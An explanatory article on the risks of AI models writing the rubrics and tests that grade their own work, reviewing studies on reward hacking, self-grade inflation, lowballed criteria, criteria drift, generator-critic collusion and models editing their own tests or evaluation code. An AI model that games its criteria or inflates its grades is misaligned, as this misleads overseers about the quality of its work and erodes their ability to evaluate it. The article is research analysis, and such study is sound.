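# Risks when AI systems write the criteria used to evaluate their own outputs

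## How AI systems come to write the criteria for their own work

Developers judge the output of an AI system against criteria, such as a list of what a good medical answer contains, a set of tests that a program must pass, or a statement of what a finished feature does. People used to write nearly all of these criteria, but AI systems now write many of them, and often the same system also produces the work. This saves a great deal of expert labour, but it also lets the system influence how its own work is judged.

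Most of these systems are language models, programs that continue a text piece by piece using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line, that works through a task over many steps. After the first round of learning, developers usually train a model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it amounts to a rule for what to do in each situation. The reward is the algorithm's only information about the quality of the work, so if a poor answer gets a high reward, training produces more answers like it. Scoring well in this way, without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure,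 is called reward hacking.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can supply the reward by comparing a result with the known answer or running a program against tests. Medical advice and essays cannot be checked this way. To supply a reward in such cases, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics, which are lists of criteria, usually weighted. For each of roughly 40,000 questions in medicine and science, a large model (GPT-4o or o3-mini) read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. The paper gives the cost of human annotation as the reason for having a model write them.

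### The rubric score

Turning a rubric into a reward takes one short calculation. Each criterion has a weight w, and a judge records c = 1 if the answer meets the criterion and c = 0 if it does not. For a rubric of k criteria,

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

or, in words, the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. An answer that meets one of two essential criteria, along with one important and one optional criterion, therefore scores 2.0 out of 3.0, or 0.67. A right-or-wrong check on a mathematics problem is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion. Other ways of combining the verdicts exist. A judge can read the whole list and give one overall mark, for instance, and this did best in the same experiments. The weighted sum is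 still the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026).

Under this formula, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, a response that misses a critical criterion can win back the lost reward by meeting easier ones. The denominator also includes only the criteria that the rubric's author wrote, so failing a requirement the author left out doesn't lower the score.

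### Three jobs

Writing the criteria, doing the work and applying the criteria are separate jobs. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives each its own symbol in its formal description of the field. The system that does the work is the generator, and the system that applies the criteria and gives a verdict is the critic. Criteria are self-written when the generator, or a copy of the same model, writes them for work the generator will produce. Outside criteria come from someone else, and the generator cannot change them.

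A single model can write the rubrics, answer the questions, judge the answers, or do any combination of these. Gunjal and colleagues used different models for each job. Large models wrote the rubrics, a much smaller one (Qwen2.5-7B) answered the questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a rubric for each request and then answered the request, while a separate model checked the answer against that rubric and another from a dataset.

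The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the same model to do tasks and to judge the results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on a family of large models, describes dropping the usual separate reward model. On tasks with no simple check, the model under training scores attempts against rubrics, and training improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek says the resulting scores are highly robust because the model's reasoning ability feeds into its judging, but a blind spot could carry over in the same way.

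In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), a single model writes research reports in one role and, in another, selects the rubric and scores the reports. The evaluator role earns a separate reward when its rubrics produce consistent results across several reports on the same question. Consistency is a weak proxy for quality, since several reports can share a fault.

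Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, trained an agent that splits a large task into subtasks and hands each to a fresh copy of itself. The agent invents the subtasks as it goes, so no answer key exists for them. Before a copy starts, its parent writes a rubric for the subtask, and the system freezes the rubric so it can't be changed to fit the result. After the copy finishes, another run of the same model judges whether it completed the subtask. If it didn't, the score is zero. Otherwise, the model scores each criterion between 0 and 1, and the weighted total becomes the copy's reward.

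Lyu and colleagues were concerned that if success on the main task also served as the reward for writing rubrics, the two skills could adapt to each other, and rubric scores would rise with no gain in quality. They therefore trained rubric-writing on outside evidence. Several copies of the model attempt the same subtask, and a program or a separate judge determines which attempts succeeded. The rubric receives a penalty whenever a successful attempt doesn't outscore a failed one by a set margin. If a rubric is so easy that every attempt gets full marks, the penalty is the whole margin for every pair of successful and failed attempts.

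A model's consistency in applying its own criteria is little evidence that the criteria are good. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) studied how models write criteria separately from how they apply them, because earlier work had assumed that self-written rubrics were reliable. The five models they tested applied their own rubrics fairly consistently, but agreed much less with one another and with human raters.

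### Tests, definitions of "done" and evaluations

Outside training, the most common self-written criteria are probably software tests, short programs that run other code and check what it does. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed runs by six models on the same 500 software problems. The instructions suggested testing unusual cases and left the rest to the model. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote at least one test file on 97.6% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.5 on 83.6% and GPT-5.2 on only 2.4%, though GPT-5.2 solved nearly as many problems as Claude Opus 4.5. Official tests that the agents did not write decided the result, so a weak self-written test could mislead an agent but could not raise its score.

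Ordinary software projects provide less outside checking of an agent's work. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined changes that five coding agents had submitted to real projects. Of the 4,387 submissions that altered the code itself, 49.6% also added or altered tests. Among the accepted Python submissions that the researchers could measure, the project's existing tests ran none of the new lines in 64.8% of cases, so any automated test of those lines had to come from the agent. Agents also edit existing tests, as they did in 1,500 of the 2,671 submissions that touched test files. Such edits can be legitimate, for example when the program's intended behavior has changed, but a test that the agent is free to edit no longer counts as an outside criterion.

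An agent can also propose what counts as "done" before it starts a task. In a coding system that Anthropic built around its Claude models, one agent proposed what it would build next and how to verify success, and a second agent had to agree before the first wrote any code.

The stakes are higher when a model works on its developer's evaluations of that same model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic tested it for dangerous capabilities and used the results to help choose safeguards. Anthropic reports in the system card, its published account of the model's abilities and risks, that staff used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for evaluating it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. People had decided what to measure, but a change to the measurement code can alter both what a criterion means in practice and whether the model meets it.

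Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could influence the tools used to measure it. It added that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand. The company judged the risk not significant for Opus 4.6 because the model's training was unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and because it had found no evidence of such goals. That lack of evidence is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and Anthropic did not specify in that passage which tests the model had helped to repair. The company said it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations. Benchmark scores could no longer settle whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions, including a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could. Nothing in the account suggests that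 Opus 4.6 tampered with a test, but the account is evidence that a leading developer has let a model work on tests used in decisions about its own safety.

### Lowballing, criteria drift and collusion

Suppose a task needs ten equally weighted features and the model can deliver seven. Under a rubric written by someone else that lists all ten, the work scores 7/10. If the model instead writes a rubric that lists only its five easiest features, and builds those, it scores 5/5. The score rises from 0.7 to 1.0, but the user gets two fewer features.

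This is lowballing, which means setting criteria or targets below what the author could achieve or below what the task requires. The fault is in the criteria, since the model built what the rubric listed and the critic applied the rubric correctly. Criteria can be too low in one of these ways and not the other. A rubric that listed only the seven features the model could build would match its ability but still fall short of what the task requires.

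Yu and colleagues foresaw that a model could earn a high reward under their method by writing a few trivial criteria. Their reward is 0.3 times the score on the outside rubric, plus 0.5 times the score on the model's own rubric, plus 0.2 times a format term. For output in the right format, that term is 1 for ten criteria and falls linearly to 0 at five and fifteen. In the running example, suppose the model builds seven features whatever criteria it writes, so the outside score is always 0.7, and the critic makes no mistakes.

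| Rubric the model writes | Score on own rubric | Format term | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten features | 0.7 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Five easiest features | 1.0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Five easiest features, split into ten criteria | 1.0 | 1 | 0.91 |

The full rubric scores higher than the short one only because of the format term. Without that term, the short rubric would score 0.71 and the full one 0.56. But counting criteria does not measure how difficult they are, and a rubric that splits the same five features into smaller criteria scores higher than both.

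Criteria drift is a change in the criteria after work has begun or someone has seen the outputs. For example, a model starts with all ten features on its list, finds that three do not work, relabels them as future improvements and reports 7/7. This is again a fault in how the model wrote the criteria. Siro and colleagues trace the term to a 2024 study by Shankar and colleagues, who found that people often form their criteria as they look at a model's outputs. Drift can therefore come from honestly learning what the task needed. Shan and Shao use almost the same phrase for a slower process, which is a risk when the rubric and policy keep updating together during training.

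In collusion, the rubric stays at ten features and the generator delivers seven, but the critic marks all ten as met. The failure is in applying the criteria. The generator and critic could in principle coordinate on purpose, but collusion can also be tacit, arising from shared blind spots or shared rewards. A model that misunderstood a requirement while building a feature, for instance, may misunderstand it again while checking the feature. Lowballing, drift and collusion can each produce a perfect score, so the score alone doesn't show which of them has happened, or whether any has. In the example, only the outside rubric exposes them, with a score of 5/10 for the lowballed work and 7/10 in the other two cases.

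Criteria can also be bad because of simple mistakes. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) describes a task that required one exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, from documents that reported no prevention trials. The honest answer is that the documents do not support any figure. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a probability of zero. An answer that another model wrote to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. The Sonnet model was not going to answer the question, so the mistake could not have raised its own score. A faulty self-written rubric is therefore poor evidence of self-serving behaviour until someone compares it with the rubrics the same model writes for others.

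People who accept that all these failures are possible still disagree about who should write the criteria. Some think the system doing the work should, because working out what a good result requires is part of producing one. Others think nobody should write the test for their own work, however capable or well-meaning they are. A third group thinks a system can write honest criteria for its own work if it is rewarded for setting honest targets and someone else reviews the criteria before the work begins.

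## The view that the system doing the work should write the criteria

People who favour self-written criteria argue first that the generator's knowledge helps it write them. A model that has just read forty papers on a rare disease can write criteria that nobody would have thought of beforehand, such as requiring an explanation of why two trials disagree. Language models also learn a good deal about judging work during pretraining. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) argues that current methods leave most of this knowledge unused, and that every outside source of reward "imposes a ceiling". People cannot supervise abilities beyond their own, commercial models create dependence on their makers, and answer keys exist only in some fields, whereas a model's own judgement should improve as the model does.

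To test this, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, both to write rubrics and to answer requests. An even smaller, fixed model scored the answers using the rubrics. A rubric earned more reward when it led to a larger scoring advantage for a recent answer over one from earlier in training. This assumes that later answers are better. The trained model averaged 69.3% over twelve benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), compared with 66.7% for the same model trained using rubrics written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

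Two of their other results weaken the argument from knowledge. When one model wrote the rubrics and a separate model answered, the average was again 69.3%. The finished rubric writer also helped train models it had never worked with, including Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 46.9% with the writer's rubrics and 45.7% with GPT-4.1's. So most of the gain seems to come from training the rubric writer on current answers, and it matters less whether the writer also does the work. The clear advantage of a single model was that it needed half the memory.

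A model that writes both the answer and the criteria can also make the same mistake in both. On one mathematics question, the trained rubric put 80% of its weight on a criterion that contained the expected answer, a maximum area of 144. If the model had calculated the wrong area, a rubric like this would have rewarded that answer.

### Why fixed criteria stop working

Criteria can lose their use as a model improves. Many of these training algorithms compare several answers to the same question. If r is an answer's reward, μ the average reward for the group and σ the spread of the rewards, then

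advantage = (r − μ) / σ

and the algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that all eight answers in a group meet a criterion worth one point. The point raises every r by 1 and μ by 1, so r − μ stays the same and the criterion teaches the model nothing. Researchers call such a criterion saturated. A criterion that every answer fails is equally useless.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoRubrics* that a fixed rubric may be too strict to tell weak answers apart early in training and then become too easy, which also leaves room for shortcuts that satisfy the criteria without improving the work. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also criticizes rubrics that cannot follow changes in the model being trained. Those who think the generator should write the criteria conclude that the rubric writer should learn alongside the generator.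 Ding and colleagues built both from one base model so that they would have similar abilities.

Writing new criteria is not enough to keep a system's standards from slipping. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had one model solve mathematics problems and also write criteria for the reasoning. A criterion counted only if some attempts met it and others did not, and if meeting it correlated with getting the right final answer. The model earned a reward for the share of its criteria that passed this test. Its rubrics became harder to satisfy over training with this reward, but easier when the researchers removed it. The test relied on known answers, an outside check that open-ended tasks lack.

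### Scale and guidance

Experts also cannot write a rubric for every request. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,800 hours of human labour for a benchmark of 101 research requests and 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per request. The team accepted that much work partly because people who only review a model's draft may anchor on it. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, still took people about 150 hours of rubric work, even though models had written the first drafts. If the criteria have to respond to the model's latest answers, nobody can write them all before training starts.

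This is a good argument for having a model write criteria, but the model need not be the generator. In one of the experiments described below, GPT-4.1 wrote new criteria throughout a training run on 3,000 medical questions for about $186. Generating more criteria also doesn't make up for lower quality. In *RubricBench* (2026), a small number of human-written criteria did better than full sets written by models, and generating more did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32.

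One argument for this view is that writing down what a good result requires helps the system produce one. In its *GPT-5 prompting guide*, OpenAI suggests telling the model to write a private rubric of five to seven categories before it builds a web app, and to start again if the work falls short in any of them. OpenAI says users found that this improved quality, but gives no measurements. Sheng and colleagues measured an improvement in their model's reasoning when they put its own rubrics in the prompt as hints. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses answers written with the rubric in view as improved training examples. The same idea underlies Yu and colleagues' practice of having a model write a rubric before each answer, and the practice of letting employees help set their own goals.

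A self-written rubric can give this help without deciding the verdict, since a model could plan its work with its own list while a grader scores that work with a different one. The evidence on guidance therefore supports letting the generator write criteria, but not letting them determine its reward.

### Learning what to ask for from current answers

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. The rubrics used to train it changed during training. Before training, the system searched the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the documents it found. A rubric written from memory can cover only what its writer already knows, so it could not require a report to discuss a drug's main trial if that trial was published last month.

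To see how much the search mattered, the researchers trained the same early version of the model for 500 steps with each of three kinds of fixed criteria. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 54.8 with one general instruction for all questions, 55.6 with rubrics written from memory and 56.7 with rubrics based on a search. The rubrics written from memory raised the score on a benchmark of scientific literature from 73.4 to 83.2 but lowered scores on the other three, including a drop from 37.5 to 34.8 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with expert-written rubrics.

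During training, DR Tulu writes several answers to each question. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, their search results and the current rubric. It then adds positive criteria for strengths or facts that the rubric does not cover, and negative criteria for undesirable behaviour. For example, a new criterion can penalise answers that copy passages word for word to get a better citation score. The system scores every answer on every criterion, discards criteria on which all the answers score the same, and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. The initial criteria, which are based on searches, stay in use throughout training. Adding the evolving criteria improved the average score by up to 2 points, and the improvement grew as training went on.

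The rubric writer has more information than the generator had during any one attempt, because it can compare several answers and use everything their searches found. Shao and colleagues designed the method around this advantage. This makes the argument from knowledge more precise. Reading the work helps a model write criteria for it, but an outside model such as GPT-4.1 can read the work too. Changing the criteria after seeing answers is also a deliberate form of criteria drift, though every answer in the group is judged by the same new criteria.

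Shao and colleagues tested whether DR Tulu was simply learning from a stronger model. They replaced the GPT models that wrote the rubrics and judged the outputs with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu had started from. After 1,000 steps the average had risen by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. People who think the generator should write the criteria can fairly cite this result, though the rubric writer was the original Qwen3-8B and not the model in training. Shao and colleagues left it to future work to test the model in training as the rubric writer.

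### How EvoRubric works

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, did let the model in training write its own criteria. (Ding and colleagues' EvoRubrics is a separate system.) They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 3,000 requests each in medicine, writing and science. Before training, the starting model wrote a base rubric of two to eight criteria for each request, and these criteria never changed. Training then repeated the following steps.

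1. The model writes eight answers to a request.
2. The same model, under different instructions, reads the answers, the base rubric and any criteria saved earlier. It writes four candidate rubrics of up to ten criteria each, aimed at differences that the existing criteria miss.
3. A frozen copy of the starting model screens the new criteria. It rejects any that are false, impossible to measure, repetitive or trivial, and any that reward mere length or an irrelevant style.
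4. A frozen outside grader, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, checks all eight answers against the criteria that remain.
5. The system rewards the model for both its answers and its rubrics. The candidate rubric that agrees best with the others adds its criteria to a memory, which holds at most ten per request. Criteria that every answer now satisfies drop out.

One medical request was about storing insulin. The base rubric included the general rule that opened insulin keeps for up to 28 days at room temperature. One of the eight answers mentioned that insulin degludec, a long-acting type, keeps for 56 days, and the model wrote a new criterion for giving storage times by type. If none of the answers had mentioned the difference, comparing them would not have revealed the gap in the rubric.

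The reward for writing a rubric has three parts. Let v be the share of its criteria that pass the screen, and d the share of those that separate the answers, meaning that some answers meet the criterion and others do not. Let a be the correlation between the scores this rubric gives the eight answers and the average scores from the other rubrics, with negative correlations counted as zero. Leaving aside small penalties for long or lopsided rubrics,

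reward = v × (1 + d + a)

Suppose a rubric has five criteria. Four pass the screen, and three of those four separate the answers. If the rubric's correlation with the other rubrics is 0.5, its reward is 0.8 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) = 1.8. A rubric of five easy criteria that every answer meets earns at most 1.0, even if all five pass the screen, and the system does not use it to score the answers. Lowballing therefore earns a lower reward than writing informative criteria. The model is supposed to return an empty list when the existing criteria are enough, but an empty list earns nothing, so the model has a reason to add criteria anyway.

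Agreement among the four rubrics is a weak safeguard when the same model writes them all, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that "consensus itself does not establish correctness". Only the screen checks whether a criterion makes sense.

### Results and audits

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training, judged the final answers against the benchmarks' own criteria. At the 8B size, EvoRubric averaged 56.28 over five benchmarks in three training runs. The strongest matched baseline, in which an untrained model of the same size kept writing new criteria, averaged 53.19. Fixed rubrics gave 52.90, and the model scored 48.30 before this training. At 14B, EvoRubric averaged 61.13 and the strongest baseline 59.07.

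These figures only partly support the argument from adaptation. Updating the criteria with an untrained writer improved on fixed rubrics by just 0.29 points at 8B and 0.02 at 14B. Nearly all the improvement came with a trained writer and the checks around it. No baseline trained a separate rubric writer with the same rewards, so the comparison cannot show how much of it was due to the generator writing its own criteria.

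The researchers then ran ablations, in which they removed parts of the system one at a time and repeated the medical training at 8B.

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 34.19 | 49.25 |
| Full system | 45.13 | 53.75 |
| No training on rubric writing | 41.58 | 49.93 |
| No reward for separating answers | 38.92 | 51.11 |
| No reward for agreement | 40.80 | 50.16 |
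| No memory | 42.26 | 52.41 |
| No screen | 43.13 | 47.81 |

Every part helped on both benchmarks. Without the reward for separating answers, the HealthBench score was no better than the 38.89 achieved with fixed rubrics. Without the screen, the model did worse on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, after training than before it.

The same model scored 42.25 on HealthBench and 52.92 on LLMEval-Med when GPT-4.1 wrote the evolving criteria. EvoRubric's lead on LLMEval-Med is smaller than the variation between its own training runs. Expert-written base rubrics made little difference once the model could add criteria. The HealthBench score was 44.64 with expert-written base rubrics and 45.13 with model-written ones. When the rubrics were fixed, using expert-written ones improved the result by almost 3 points.

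Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics also audited the saved criteria for 20 requests. Without the screen, they judged 75 of 192 criteria (39.06%) invalid after the fourth and final pass through the training data, including 30 that conflicted with medical facts. With the screen, 8 of 157 (5.10%) were invalid. Both shares had risen with every pass, from 12.08% without the screen and 1.08% with it, so the screen greatly reduced the decay but did not stop it.

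The criteria also became less varied. The researchers measured effective diversity, the share of saved criteria that were valid, distinct from one another and absent from the base rubric. It fell from 89.19% after the first pass to 75.16% after the fourth, or from about 165 distinct criteria to 118. Invalid criteria explain only about 4 of the 14 percentage points. The rest comes from valid criteria that repeated each other or the base rubric. Some of this decline may be harmless, because a better model has fewer faults to find, but it could also mean that the rubric writer had begun to repeat a few kinds of criteria.

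In a blind comparison of answers to 50 medical requests, the annotators preferred EvoRubric's answer overall in 48% of cases and the GPT-4.1 version's answer in 38%. EvoRubric did much better on conciseness and relevance, but it lost on completeness more often than it won, 46% to 36%. The completeness result is a reason for caution, because a rubric's omissions are the hardest faults to see from the score.

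### Self-writing inside fixed limits

The model in EvoRubric writes criteria, but it cannot change the base rubrics, the screen or the grader. The base rubric also determines half of the reward for answers, and saved and new criteria share the other half. The results therefore support letting a model write its own criteria within fixed limits, but not without them. Without the screen, more than a third of the saved criteria were invalid, even though the base rubrics and the grader were still fixed.

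In one experiment, Ding and colleagues removed the expert rubrics that had anchored their rubric writer. The writer earned reward for criteria that were varied, separated the answers, and led to revisions that scored higher under those same criteria. On HealthBench, the small model trained this way earned 34.00% of the available points, compared with 22.48% before training and 27.75% when trained on expert rubrics alone. On the other three benchmarks, it did worse than the untrained model. Its rate of following every constraint in an instruction fell from 47.76% to 34.47%, while the version anchored by expert rubrics reached 53.92%.

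Self-writing cannot fully explain the drop, since training on fixed expert rubrics lowered that last score even further, to 32.50%. But the unanchored writer also drifted towards safety criteria, which were prominent in its medical training data. It became much better at judging answers about safety and worse at judging whether answers followed instructions. Ding and colleagues warn that building both roles from one model may amplify shared biases. They ran each experiment only once, and even in their study an outside judge applied the criteria.

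Supporters of this view can reply that the limits need not come from anyone more capable than the generator. EvoRubric's screen is the model's own starting version, and the judge in *EvoLM* has about a fifth as many parameters as the model it judges. EvoLM also worked without base rubrics or a screen. However, its benchmark average is weak evidence that its criteria were sound, because EvoRubric without its screen still beat the GPT-4.1 version on HealthBench, 43.13 to 42.25, even though 39% of its saved criteria were invalid.

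Supporters of this view can also say that a fixed standard and a changing one can be combined, with a permanent base rubric holding the essential requirements while the generator adds what it learns from the work. This is the reading of the evidence that best supports their side, but it gives up part of the original claim. If human supervision limits a model because people cannot judge work beyond their own ability, a frozen copy of a weaker model limits it too. EvoRubric's frozen screen agreed with the human annotators on 78.5% of criteria at the 8B size, and it could not improve as the generator did. Replacing it with a newer copy might raise the limit, but the model in training would then be changing the check on its own criteria.

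## The view that nobody should write the test for their own work

Supporters of strict separation argue that the generator gains from easy criteria and that even an honest author tends to miss its own mistakes. They can accept that the generator knows its task better than anyone else, but they think someone else should write and apply the criteria, and that the generator should be unable to change the criteria or how they are applied. Software engineers have long had a similar rule. Ghanem (2026) explains in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that the IEEE's standard for checking software counts verification as independent only if the checking organisation is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer.

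### Why inflating the grade beats doing the task

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) states the objection about incentives mathematically. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of the work instead of doing the work. Suppose a model receives a reward between 0 and 1 in every round, and one action, such as giving itself the top grade, always earns 1 whatever the quality of the work. Honest work earns at most r on average, where r < 1. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

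A model that inflates its grade in every round collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is the most that any behaviour could earn. A model that works honestly in the first round and does as well as possible afterwards collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The gain from inflating is therefore at least

1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

This is positive for every γ, so giving more weight to the future does not make honesty pay.

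In the earlier example of a model that can build seven of ten features, r is 0.7 and the model gains 0.3 per round by inflating its score. Mixing in an outside score reduces this gain but doesn't eliminate it. Under Yu and colleagues' formula, where the model's own rubric determines half the reward, the gain is 0.15.

The lemma describes the best behaviour for earning reward, which training may or may not find. To see what training does find, Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. A program scored the summaries by their overlap with reference summaries. In the first condition, the model did not grade itself and the outside score was the reward. In the second, the model graded itself, but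 the outside score was still the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same instructions, so a difference between them comes from using the model's grade as the reward.

On summaries, Llama's self-graded reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under outside grading, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. When the self-grade was the reward, inflation (the average self-grade minus the accuracy) was about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while still inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and exploit the grading at the same time.

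When the self-grade did not affect the reward, inflation on summaries was still about 0.55. Tying the grade to the reward added about 0.37, so more than half of the inflation on summaries was overconfidence that occurred without an incentive. On the other two tasks, inflation without the incentive was near zero or negative.

Both models were small, and the manipulation only required the model to choose a high number. Writing criteria gives a model less direct control, because a separate critic may still apply them. The lemma applies to self-written criteria only if the generator can always write a rubric that it is sure to meet, and that rubric always counts. EvoRubric breaks this condition by dropping criteria that every answer meets. The lemma is therefore a strong argument against letting a model set its own reward unchecked, but a weaker one against well-screened self-written criteria.

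Africa and Ting go further in their online summary of the paper, calling strict separation "likely a necessary condition" for reliably making AI systems pursue the intended aims. They warn that it may not be sufficient, because a more capable model could inflate its grades to influence whether its developer deploys it, even if the grades did not affect its reward. At the time of writing, they did not consider self-evaluation a large problem because developers usually filter the resulting data before training on it. They were more concerned about future systems that learn continuously without supervision.

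### What a better grader cannot repair

Those who favour self-written criteria can hand the grading to a strong outside model, as Guan and colleagues did. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a stronger grader helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with rubrics from a large collection that other models had generated. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, which is cheap and makes many errors, and others used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies, which had no part in the training, then checked the answers against the same rubrics.

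At regular intervals during training, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The most common error with both graders was to mark a criterion with two requirements as met when the answer satisfied only one. Using the strong grader therefore removed most, but not all, of the errors in applying the criteria.

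Using a strong grader did not fix the criteria themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader to the same model before this training. A panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

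The likely reason is what the rubrics rewarded. In a sample of 500, criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or for leaving something out carried 8.6%. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to state a maximum daily dose. An answer that states the wrong dose still meets it, so even a perfect grader would have to award the point. It is much easier for a rubric's author to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

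This evidence is limited because the judges were all models, the researchers ran each configuration once, and they did not retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics to confirm the cause. More importantly for the argument about separation, the rubrics led to worse answers even though the model in training had not written them. The study supports the claim that whoever writes the criteria influences the model in ways that better grading cannot undo, but it doesn't show that outsiders use this influence well. Even in HealthBench, where doctors wrote the rubrics, criteria that call for including something carry 76.1% of the weight. This is also a reason to be cautious about EvoRubric's gains on HealthBench, since a longer answer that covers more points can score well there while being worse overall.

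A separate experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that control over a small part of the reward can be enough to skew what a model learns. They trained Qwen3-4B with a normal rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer contained an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The model began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. Training on medical questions without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

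Such a bonus works like an extra criterion unrelated to quality. The model had to find it by trial and error, but a generator that writes its own criteria could add one directly. Supporters of separation can therefore argue that such a generator has a reason to leave out whatever it does badly, whereas outside authors leave gaps by accident.

### One misreading in both the work and the test

Self-written tests can miss errors even when the author has nothing to gain. Suppose a user asks a model for a function that returns a list of scores in ascending order. The model misreads this as a request to rearrange the user's own list, and writes the following Python function and test.

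```python
def sort_scores(scores):
    scores.sort()

scores = [3, 1, 2]
sort_scores(scores)
assert scores == [1, 2, 3]
```

The last line stops the program with an error if the list is not in order. The list is in order, so the test passes. But the function returns nothing, so a user who writes `ranking = sort_scores(scores)` gets an empty value instead of the ranking. Someone who had read only the request would have checked what the function returns and found the fault.

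*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined a sample of 100 invalid model-written tests and found that 28% expected behaviour that the specification did not require. When the model that invented such a requirement also writes the program, the program may well satisfy it.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much faulty code distorts the tests written after it. They had five models write programs for standard programming tasks and kept the faulty ones, except those with the most obvious faults. The models' tests caught about 14% of the faults when written after the faulty code, compared with 25% when written independently of it. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the faulty code becoming part of the text the model is continuing, which influences what the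 model treats as correct behaviour.

Much of this harm can be avoided without a different author, because the same models wrote better tests when they couldn't see the code. Those tests still missed three-quarters of the faults. Shared misreadings probably explain only part of this, since the faults were hard to find and models generally write weak tests. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models had an explicit description of the intended behaviour.

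Ghanem expresses the cost of shared blind spots in a formula. Let b be the probability that the builder makes an error on a given task, and t the probability that the checker misses that error. Averaged over all tasks,

share of tasks with an undetected error = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the same tasks are hard for both. Suppose that 10 of 100 requests are ambiguous, and the builder gets exactly those 10 wrong. The checker would miss an error on the same 10 and on 10 others. The builder's error rate is then 10% and the checker's miss rate is 20%, so if their failures were unrelated, about 2 errors in 100 tasks would escape. In fact all 10 escape, and the covariance accounts for the other 8 percentage points.

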